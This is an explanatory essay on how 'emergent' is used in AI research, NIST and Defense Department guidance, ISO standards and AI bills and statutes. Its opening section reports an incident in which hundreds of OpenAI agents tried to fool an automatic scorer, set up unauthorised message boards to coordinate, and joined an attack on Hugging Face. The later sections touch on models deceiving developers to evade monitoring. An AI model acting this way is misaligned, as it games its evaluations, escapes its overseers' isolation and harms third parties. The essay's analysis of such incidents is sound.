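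*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Because of an accident in the test's design, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and joined the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents divided up the work, and one of them issued about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. The investigators had to rely on AI systems that made mistakes to do most of the reading, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

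A test of one agent could have shown parts of this behaviour. A single agent with an impossible task might well have tried to cheat, since reward hacking is common. A tester could also have shown one agent a staged message board to see whether it would join in. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the real board during the attack quickly took part. If a staged board had the same effect, a single run would have revealed the problem about nine times out of ten.

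That test would have worked only if someone had thought of a message board beforehand and the agent had treated the staged one as real. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group of agents reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. A lone agent would have no reason to do this, since it has nobody to pass the results to. This part of the incident fits the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* well, and it looks like the kind of case its authors had not yet seen in February 2025.

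The 700 agents may have done better than one simply because they made more attempts, which would be accumulation. The investigation did not test this by running the same number of agents with no means of communication and comparing the best results. The sacrificed experiments are still good evidence of real interaction, because they were valuable only for what other agents learned from them.

The incident also resembles the accidents Leveson describes. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, which its makers had not specifically designed to keep users apart. The store could pass every test of its own function and still let the agents communicate, even though OpenAI had planned to isolate them.

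OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour unintended. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so OpenAI may have intended the general skill but not this use of it.

Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 4 July, four days before the main board appeared, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage that led OpenAI to open a security investigation. According to Fortune, the company later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

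## How standards and official guidance use the word

Researchers mostly call abilities and behaviours emergent. Official guidance often applies the word to risks, and "emergent risk" usually means a new risk. The same documents also use the word in its technical senses but seldom define them, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency for organisations in any industry that build or use AI. Its central chapter, also published online as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risks), map (identify risks in context), measure (assess and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them).

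The core of NIST's framework mentions "existing and emergent risks" twice, once where NIST recommends diverse teams and once where it discusses measurement. The contrast with "existing" gives "emergent" the newly-arising-risk reading, in which a risk has only just appeared or is about to. The other readings fit badly, because a property of a whole system or a behaviour that nobody programmed may have existed for years. Elsewhere in the document, NIST describes the framework as designed to address "new risks as they emerge".

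The outcome MEASURE 3.1 is harder to interpret. It says organisations should have the methods, staff and documents to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". If "emergent" meant unexpected, as it does in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, it would repeat "unanticipated". If it means newly arising, each word adds something. A bank may foresee that criminals will clone its customers' voices once the software is cheap enough, and that risk is emergent but anticipated. The bank may also discover that its chatbot has given worse answers in Welsh since launch, a risk that existed but that nobody anticipated. In everyday use, "emergent" can also describe a risk that someone has only just noticed, but such a risk would usually count as unanticipated, so the narrower sense of a risk that has recently appeared fits the list better.

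This argument depends on the drafters having chosen each word carefully, which is safer to assume of a statute than of guidance. There is also some evidence against its conclusion. NIST suggests tracking risks by factors such as "intended and actual performance", and a tester would find unprogrammed behaviour by comparing the two. But that advice covers all three kinds of risk in the list, so it cannot settle the meaning of one of them.

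NIST also uses "emergent risks" in a paragraph on why AI risks are hard to measure and in the introduction to the manage function. Neither passage has a contrasting word nearby, but in both the phrase most naturally means newly arising risks, since the core uses it that way.

Appendix B, by contrast, lists ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software, including the difficulty of predicting failures in "emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models". Unprogrammed behaviour fits best here, because the appendix as a whole compares AI with code that people wrote line by line. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads the passage in much the same way, glossing it as "who would have thought it would do that?" Although the mention of large scale suggests a scale jump, NIST doesn't compare large models with small ones. The difficulty it describes is also in predicting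 how the properties fail, whereas a scale jump is about when they appear. Everyone may know that a model can translate and still be unable to say which sentences it will get wrong.

In the executive summary, NIST also explains that risks and benefits "can emerge from the interplay" of a system's technology with social factors, such as who operates it and which other AI systems it interacts with. This describes a system-level property, although NIST uses only the verb "emerge". A reader who interpreted "emergent" in MEASURE 3.1 this way would look for very different risks from one who took it to mean new.

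One stated aim of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is to offer "taxonomy, terminology, definitions". The framework defines "risk", "risk tolerance" and "AI system", but not "emergent".

### How researchers at Berkeley understood it

NIST invited comments on its drafts. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter from five researchers, asked NIST to keep its passages on the "emergent properties of AI systems". The researchers mentioned these properties together with "unintended consequences" and welcomed new testing to monitor the risks of such properties. They apparently took an emergent property to be something unintended that a tester can find in a system, which is close to unprogrammed behaviour.

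Other ideas appear in a footnote on dangers to society. One danger is that harms may be absent when a developer releases a model and appear later, because of new uses or "qualitative shifts in capabilities arising from quantitative scaling". Steinhardt defined emergence almost exactly this way in the same year, but the UC Berkeley researchers call the danger "latent risk". Another danger is a system-level property: failures that tests of single units miss and that "emerge from correlated decisions" across many users or copies of a system. People who knew the research well were therefore using several of the ideas side by side, without reserving the word "emergence" for any one of them.

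The researchers also commented on a sentence in the draft that said organisations "will want to identify and track" emergent risks. They thought this might not be accurate and proposed saying that doing so would enhance an organisation's risk management. NIST used their wording in the final text. The researchers didn't explain in their comment which risks are emergent, and neither did NIST in the final sentence. Perhaps both assumed the everyday meaning.

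Four of the five later helped write a more detailed guide for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The guide recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover "dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities, or other emergent properties". The word "other" implies that dangerous capabilities are emergent, however gradually they developed. This is loose, since a developer may deliberately train a model to find security flaws. But testers can follow the advice without settling the definition, because it specifies a method and gives examples of what to look for. The guide also lists "incremental scale-up" among the ways to reduce risk. Increasing a model's size in steps is a sensible precaution against scale jumps, and the guide can recommend it without calling anything emergent.

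### The generative AI profile

In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework, covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), often called the generative AI profile, suggests actions under many of the framework's outcomes, and two of those actions use the word "emergent".

One action NIST suggests is to set up processes for "identifying emergent GAI system risks" (GAI is generative AI) and to consult outsiders in doing so. NIST lists it under an outcome about risks that current techniques cannot easily measure. Newly arising risk is again the likeliest meaning, since outsiders often hear of new problems first, but the case for it is weaker than in the core. NIST labels the action as relevant to confabulation, the confident production of false content, which was already a known problem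 in 2024. The other label is for problems in how people and AI systems interact, which fit the system-level reading at least as well.

In the other action, NIST advises organisations to check their data for features that could stand in for a person's demographic group, such as dialect, or otherwise give rise to "emergent bias". A lending model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity may still learn to treat dialect as a sign of it. This behaviour is unprogrammed, because nobody wrote a rule for it. Specialists in fairness may understand "emergent bias" differently. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Friedman and Nissenbaum used the phrase for bias that arises only after people start using a finished system, for example because the actual users differ from those its designers expected. NIST probably doesn't mean this, because its advice is about training and test data.

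Neither action refers to a scale jump. NIST acknowledges that some risks are unknown because of uncertainty about the future "scale, complexity, and capabilities" of generative AI, but it excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It advises organisations to write a test plan "before developing highly capable models" and to check periodically for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a precaution that a believer in scale jumps would want. The profile also advises organisations to check whether each metric measures the concept they intend it to, which addresses the concern behind the metric effect.

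In the April 2024 draft of the profile, NIST said it would add a glossary and asked the public to suggest terms. The July version had no glossary, and NIST instead promised to develop one for its website. The July version also recommends that organisations define key terms consistently as a way to govern their own use of AI.

### The Defense Department's definition

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, defines "emergent behavior" in its glossary as coherent behaviour by a system, or by several systems together, that is "not readily predictable" even to someone who knows how each component behaves.

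The department's example is a conversation over a delayed line. Two people start speaking at once because neither can yet hear the other. Each then hears the other, stops, waits, and starts again at the same moment. The people are behaving normally and the line is only slow, but together they produce a pattern that neither person would produce alone. No AI is involved, and the people count as components of the system.

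The department's definition adds a condition about prediction to the system-level reading. Systems engineers generally omit this condition, and including it can exclude accidents that a tester ought to catch. For example, testing each part separately did not reveal the double payment that the bank's agent and the payment service caused together, but anyone who understood both parts could easily have predicted it. The double payment is therefore not emergent behaviour under the department's definition, and a test team that looked only for emergent behaviour might miss it.

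The guidebook doesn't limit testing in this way. It describes a design that pairs a high-performing machine-learning component with a simpler one known to be safe, and adds an overseer that switches between them. The Department of Defense warns that testers must then also test the overseer and the connections between the parts.

The rest of the guidebook uses the term consistently with its definition. In a table of what different certifications require, "emergent behavior" appears under interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, while the entries for safety and cybersecurity in the same row refer to worst-case behaviour. The Department of Defense also wants teams to test for emergent behaviour while developers are still working out how the armed forces will use a system, because late discoveries lead to expensive redesign. This implies that a test team has to start testing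 the whole system together with its operators early.

### The uses compared

The table gives the phrase that decides the meaning in each passage. "Probably" marks the less certain cases.

| Document and place | Deciding phrase | Reading | Does the document define the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, core | "existing and emergent risks" | Newly arising risk | No |
| NIST framework, MEASURE 3.1 | "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" | Newly arising risk | No |
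| NIST framework, on measurement | "tracking emergent risks" | Probably newly arising risk | No |
| NIST framework, manage function | "assessing emergent risks" | Probably newly arising risk | No |
| NIST framework, Appendix B | "emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models" | Probably unprogrammed behaviour | No |
| NIST generative AI profile, on risks that are hard to measure | "identifying emergent GAI system risks" | Probably newly arising risk | No |
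| NIST generative AI profile, on fairness | "give rise to emergent bias" | Unprogrammed behaviour | No |
| Department of Defense guidebook | "not readily predictable" from the components | System-level property | Yes |

None of these passages clearly uses the word to mean a sudden jump in ability with scale, and none uses it to mean an apparent jump caused by the choice of metric. The scientific dispute over whether abilities really jump therefore has little bearing on what organisations need to do to follow them.

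### International standards and the Chinese framework

The everyday meaning in NIST's core probably comes from general risk management. NIST takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, an international standard for all kinds of risk, which notes that risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's circumstances change. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the same approach to AI. ISO also has separate guidance on "emerging" risks, ISO/TS 31050 (2023), and "emerging" would have been a clearer word for NIST too.

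ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that it meets them. The organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur. It has to judge which changes are significant, but it doesn't have to decide whether any behaviour is emergent.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) groups risks by whether they are inherent in the technology, arise in its application, or follow from its wider use. This classification doesn't require a position on whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Chinese also has separate words for two of the meanings of "emergent". Researchers use *yongxian* for emergence in complex systems and language models, while *xinxing* means newly arising. An English translation of Chinese guidance may use "emergent" for both, so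 readers need the original to tell which was meant.

### Why an undefined word can work, and what it costs an auditor

An organisation can follow most of NIST's advice on emergent risks without knowing exactly what they are, because the advice is about having a process. To achieve MEASURE 3.1, a bank might appoint a risk officer, list the sources the officer will check, and keep a register of what they find. The bank could do all of this before anyone had identified an emergent risk. But if a clause set a threshold, such as requiring the bank to switch off its chatbot whenever an emergent ability appeared, the bank would need to know what counted as an emergent ability.

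NIST also leaves other choices to organisations. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Organisations decide how often to review their process and may select only some of the outcomes. The generative AI profile recommends that each organisation set its own minimum thresholds for approving a system. A small firm with one hiring tool and a developer of frontier models can therefore use the same framework.

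This ambiguity makes compliance hard to check. Suppose a customer's contract requires the bank to achieve MEASURE 3.1. The bank's risk officer reads security bulletins and AI incident reports every month and has added twelve new risks to the register. An auditor who takes "emergent" to mean newly arising would probably be satisfied. One who had worked with the Defense Department's guidebook might ask for tests of the chatbot together with the payment service and the staff who supervise it, and would find the clause unmet because the bank has none. An auditor who takes the word to mean unprogrammed behaviour would want to see the chatbot's logs compared with a written specification. NIST's text does not clearly rule out any of these interpretations.

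A definition would also help an auditor check whether the process works. An empty register may mean that no new risks arose or that nobody looked for them. The auditor could pick a published incident and see whether the bank had noticed it, but without a definition the bank can reply that the incident was not an emergent risk.

The bank can solve part of this problem by writing down what it means by "emergent" before the audit. This would fit the framework, in which NIST asks organisations to base their risk management on "transparent policies". The auditor could then hold the bank to its own definition. But the bank would have a reason to choose the definition that is cheapest to meet, and reading bulletins costs much less than testing connected systems. A customer who relies on the audit therefore needs to see the definition as well as the result.

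Vagueness would matter more in the European standards drafted for the AI Act, because a company that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with the law. If such a standard contained a clause like MEASURE 3.1, a disagreement over what "emergent" means could put that presumption in dispute.

### The case for leaving the word loose

NIST was arguably right not to define the term, because guidance that stays in use for years should not depend on the latest answer to an open scientific question. It published the framework in January 2023 and plans a formal review by 2028. A few months after publication, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps were effects of the metric. If NIST had adopted the definition that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, a company could have cited the new paper to claim that it had no emergent risks to track. Later evidence of jumps under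 continuous metrics would then have reopened the question. The *International AI Safety Report* replaced its own entry after a single year.

A loose word may also cover problems that a precise one would exclude, as the Defense Department's definition excludes the double payment. Applying a definition also takes judgement. Two testers can agree on the department's wording and still disagree over whether a behaviour was "readily predictable", especially after it has happened.

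These are good reasons not to tie general guidance to jumps in ability with scale, but weaker reasons to have no definition at all. The department's definition has its faults, but it doesn't depend on whether such jumps occur, and it gives a test team reason to look beyond the components. In the framework's core, NIST could replace "emergent risks" with "new risks", a phrase it already uses at the start of the framework. The plainer phrase would last just as long and prevent some of the auditors' disagreements. NIST could make the change in its current revision of the framework.

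## How bills and statutes use the word, or avoid it

The drafters of AI laws have mostly used other words to describe the concerns behind "emergent". An exception is the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312), which six U.S. senators from both parties introduced in November 2023. The heading of section 103 mentions standards for detecting "emergent and anomalous behavior", but the section's text does not mention emergent behaviour. The text would have added two topics to a list of subjects on which NIST may support research and voluntary standards: how to detect AI-generated content, and how to "detect and understand anomalous behavior" in AI systems and safeguard against it.

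"Anomalous" and "emergent" overlap in meaning but are not synonyms. Anomalous behaviour departs from what is normal, so a tester needs a record of normal behaviour to compare it with. Most anomalous behaviour is also unintended, which makes it similar to behaviour that is emergent in the sense of unprogrammed. But if every large model suddenly gains some ability at about the same size, that ability may be emergent in the sense of appearing abruptly with scale and still be normal for models of that size.

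In December 2024, the Senate's commerce committee replaced the bill's whole text. The reported version of the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) drops "emergent" from the heading of section 103 and changes "detect and understand" to "detect and mitigate". The simplest explanation for the new heading is that someone wanted it to match the text. That Congress ended about two weeks later without passing the bill.

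### What a heading could have done

The US Supreme Court held in 1947, in a case between a railway union and the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad, that a heading cannot limit the plain meaning of the text below it. But judges disagree about when the meaning is plain. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had got rid of undersized fish, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Five of the nine justices decided that "tangible object" in this law did not cover fish, partly because the section's heading mentioned only records. The dissenters objected that a title should not override clear words.

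In that case the heading narrowed the text. The 2023 heading of section 103 would have had to widen the text, so that "anomalous" included "emergent". That argument is weak because the text leaves out "emergent" even though the heading includes it. Either reading would have made little difference, because the section put no duty on companies, and NIST's list already ends with a general entry for anything its director considers critical to trustworthy AI.

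The result could be very different if Congress put an undefined "emergent" into a binding duty. Federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motor". In 2010, the US Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would probably compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better.

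In a similar dispute over "emergent capability", a developer could cite Wei and colleagues, an agency could cite systems engineers, and a judge who is an expert in neither field would have to decide. Congress can prevent this by defining the term or by expressly authorising an agency to define it.

### The letter that called emergence "debunked"

A month after the senators introduced S. 3312, the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about AI safety research. The committee said an analysis that had found "emergent capabilities" in AI had since been "debunked". According to the footnotes, the analysis was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, and the debunking was the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues on metric effects.

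These papers are about different things. The Microsoft researchers had early access to GPT-4 and gave it a wide range of tasks, from mathematics to drawing pictures by writing code. They concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. They based this on what that one model could do, and did not plot its abilities against scale. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4. They were responding to Wei and colleagues' claim about the shape of such plots.

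"Debunked" overstates the paper's findings even about the claims it does address, since it concludes only that some claimed jumps appear to come from the scoring. The committee could have made better objections to the Microsoft paper that have nothing to do with whether a metric is continuous. Many of its tests were informal, outsiders could not repeat them on the same early version of the model, and impressive answers may have resembled something in the training data.

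The letter mistakenly treats two meanings of "emergent" as one. A reader could conclude that the surprising abilities of large models are an illusion and that NIST need not test for them. Nothing in the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues supports that conclusion. A committee letter has no legal force, but NIST depends on Congress for its budget and has good reason to take one seriously.

### A proposal to define general-purpose AI by emergence

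In the EU, emergence came up as a possible legal test when lawmakers were deciding how the AI Act should treat systems without a fixed purpose. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, defined general-purpose systems by what the provider "intended" them to do, with examples such as speech recognition and translation. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that this definition might include methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cited a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% were unsure.

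Outside groups had proposed other definitions. One, by Gutierrez, Uuk and others, included systems that can do some tasks for which they were "not intentionally and specifically trained". This comes close to describing unprogrammed behaviour, though it doesn't use the word "emergent". A definition from the Mozilla Foundation covered systems that could serve purposes their providers had not foreseen or declared. By contrast, a third proposal based its definition on whether people could reasonably foresee that a system would perform a broad range of tasks, for example ten or more from an official EU list.

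Uuk and colleagues suggested four tests for whether a system is general-purpose, and passing an agreed threshold on any one of them would be enough. The first three were the number of distinct tasks a system can perform, how well it performs them, and how easily it adapts to new ones. The fourth was emergence, which they took from Wei and colleagues. They thought it was relevant because nobody can confine a system to a fixed set of tasks if it may develop abilities its makers do not know about.

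Uuk and colleagues also saw the main weakness of the fourth test, that qualifying systems "cannot always be identified a priori". An emergent ability observed in testing is good evidence that a system is general-purpose and so covered by the law. But a system can't safely be excluded because testers observed none, since it may have abilities that nobody has found. Uuk and colleagues concluded that emergence was "not an ideal determinant".

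It has further problems as a legal test. The 2022 definition requires testers to compare a model with smaller ones, which a company that trained only one size would not have. The proposal also treated the reported jumps as real, although the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues had appeared about a month earlier. A company could have used that paper to dispute the fourth test, but most capable models would still have qualified because they had to pass only one of the four.

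### What the AI Act uses instead

The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These criteria resemble the first two tests that Uuk and colleagues proposed, the number of tasks and the quality of performance. The definition no longer depends on the provider's intentions or on surprise, so a model can be general-purpose even if its developer planned and forecast every ability.

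The Act also uses "adaptiveness", which people can easily confuse with emergence. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes this optional. A recital defines adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. Most chatbots run on models whose parameters stay fixed between updates. If a developer releases such a model in January and users discover in March that it can write working exploits, that isn't adaptiveness, because the model hasn't changed.

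Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents and found that most legal definitions of these terms derive from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. S. 3312 also seems to have moved toward the OECD's approach. The accountability part of the 2023 version defined an AI system as an engineered system with "human-defined objectives". The 2024 version defines it as a machine-based system with "explicit and implicit objectives", which infers from its input how to produce outputs. The newer wording fits a trained network better, because much of what such a network does reflects patterns in its data that nobody set as a goal. With this wording, the drafters could cover unprogrammed behaviour without naming it.

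For the most powerful models, the Act relies on "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties. Systemic risk is a risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. The classification depends on how capable the model is, not on whether its capabilities arrived suddenly or through years of small improvements.

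The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify how its rules apply.

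### Compute as a stand-in for the unknown

None of the evidence on scale jumps supports the specific compute thresholds used in law, although these thresholds may look like an official endorsement of the idea that dangerous abilities appear at a certain scale. The highest scale at which Wei and colleagues reported an ability emerging in their main results was 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, for PaLM on Word in Context. That is a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a fortieth of the 10²⁶ that US drafters usually choose.

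Convenience explains the thresholds better. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that a developer can estimate a model's compute before training it, but nobody can measure its capabilities until afterwards. A rule that applies during development therefore needs a figure available by then.

The paper also connects the US threshold of 10²⁶ operations to uncertainty. President Biden's executive order on AI used this figure in October 2023, as did a California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The most capable models at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a model above the threshold would have been larger than any that regulators or developers had experience with. Someone who doubts that abilities jump can still accept this reason for extra scrutiny, because predictions from smooth curves are also less reliable beyond the range of the data.

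The reason for a compute threshold weakens once many models have passed it and people have become familiar with them. Compute is also only a rough guide to capability, and capability is only a rough guide to risk. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become as capable as earlier models above it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 therefore covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version replaced that clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the bill's scope. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

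US export controls on supercomputers are a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s, they defined a supercomputer by the number of operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

### "Foreseeable and material risk"

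California succeeded in enacting SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct by the model, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same phrase.

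Federal drafters have borrowed heavily from these laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares a June 2026 draft with the California and New York laws. The draft left out the condition that the harm come from a single incident. It also left out one of the critical safety incidents listed in the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

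The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, includes both. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct by a model:

- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
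- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. Like the system-level reading, this clause addresses the problem that a harmful ability may belong to a product and not to the model inside it. In the earlier example of a model that produces only faulty exploits until a bank connects it to a tool that runs code, the model probably contributed materially, so the exclusion would not apply. It would apply more easily if the other software supplied nearly all of the harmful ability.

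Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developers of the underlying model because it found that components outside the model had drawn out the behaviour. Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and "system" should mean the model plus everything else, including the interface. This distinction would help a court decide whose component did what, but a harm that results from components interacting may still have no single source.

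The *FRONTIER Act* also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular because the change must also be one that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write criteria for the term. An ability that users discover in an unchanged model is not a modification on any natural reading.

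The bill would also require the very largest developers to reduce risk until a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability into account. That would mean estimating the probability of harm from abilities nobody has found yet. The bill tells officials to consider advances in algorithms when they review its compute threshold, but it allows them only to raise the threshold, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

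The table applies the terms to one case, in which a tester discovers that a released model can write working exploits, although nobody has changed the model or how its developer deploys it.

| Term | Where it appears | Does the discovery meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous behaviour | S. 3312 | Only if writing exploits departs from what is normal for the model |
| Adaptiveness | AI Act | No, because the model has not changed |
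| High-impact capabilities | AI Act | Only if the model now matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOPs | AI Act | No, because the discovery does not affect how much compute the training used |
| Foreseeable and material risk | SB 53, *FRONTIER Act* | Yes, if a large enough cyberattack of a listed kind is now a material risk |
| Substantial modification | *FRONTIER Act* | No, because the deployment has not changed |

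The wording of federal law remains open. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) records that the House referred the *FRONTIER Act* to two committees on 23 July. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By the end of the month, it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). After the election, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline for another House bill.

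Some bills are narrower. The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, a Senate bill listed by the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, would bar federal agencies from using certain AI models. A ban on specified models can work without a theory of how models' abilities arise.

### Can an unpredicted ability create a foreseeable risk?

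One objection to the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is that it seems to leave out the abilities that worry people most. If these laws cover only foreseeable risks, and emergent abilities are by definition unpredicted, then no duty under these laws would apply to emergent abilities. A developer could even benefit from calling a harmful ability emergent, since the word would imply that nobody could have known about it in advance.

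The objection confuses two kinds of prediction. Wei and colleagues call an ability unpredictable when it can't be extrapolated from the performance of smaller models. In law, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have recognised that this kind of harm might happen. A developer may not know which of its models will be the first to write working exploits, but still know that one of them might and that criminals would use it.

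Courts have long drawn this distinction in negligence cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole and caused an explosion that badly burned one of them. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, held that the foreseeable risk of a child being burned by a lamp was enough for liability, even though the explosion could not have been foreseen.

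A year later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner*. A worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody knew at the time that the cover would react chemically in the heat. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and found the employer not liable.

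Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. A cyberattack by AI agents without human oversight is easy to foresee, but it would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would meet on a message board and attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. The lists in SB 53 and the *FRONTIER Act* are useful here because they already describe the kinds of harm in broad terms. A developer can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined a kind of cyberattack that the statute names. Harms also become easier to foresee with experience. Once researchers at OpenAI had noticed that its models tended to set up unauthorised message boards, even the details became easier to anticipate.

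These negligence cases were about compensation after an injury. The objection is even weaker against the frontier laws, which mostly tell developers what to do beforehand. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a large developer would have to publish and follow a procedure for assessing whether each of its models has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer would have to do the assessment without knowing what it would find, so being surprised by a capability would not excuse failing to check for it.

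In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the legal scholar Ryan Calo named emergence as one of three features of robots that would cause trouble for the law. Calo used the word for useful behaviour that designers cannot fully anticipate, and expected that some systems, especially when they interact, would surprise everyone involved and leave victims with nobody legally at fault. Strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, would not completely solve this, because courts still ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Calo thought the law might eventually need a different test.

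Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that technologies have no essential features that determine which legal problems they will cause, since much depends on how people use them. He described the problem of emergence as how to divide rights and responsibilities among human beings when a machine acts unpredictably. On this view, whether anyone predicted a harm does not determine who should pay for it, and a legislature could put the cost on the developer, the deployer or a shared insurance fund.

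Balkin's approach seems more useful to a drafter, and parts of current texts already fit it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual" as well as reasonably foreseeable effects, so an effect that has already occurred can count even if nobody expected it. The FRONTIER Act counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

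Calo's worry still applies to harms that are not on any list. Suppose trading agents from several companies set off a market crash that destroys $2 billion of property value, although each agent behaves normally and obeys its owner. No model has helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control, so the harm falls outside the *FRONTIER Act*'s definition even if economists had predicted it for years. The list of conduct creates this gap, not the word "foreseeable". The single-incident condition may create another. If an agent steals $20,000 from each of 60,000 people over a year, the total is $1.2 billion, but a court might count each theft as a separate incident.

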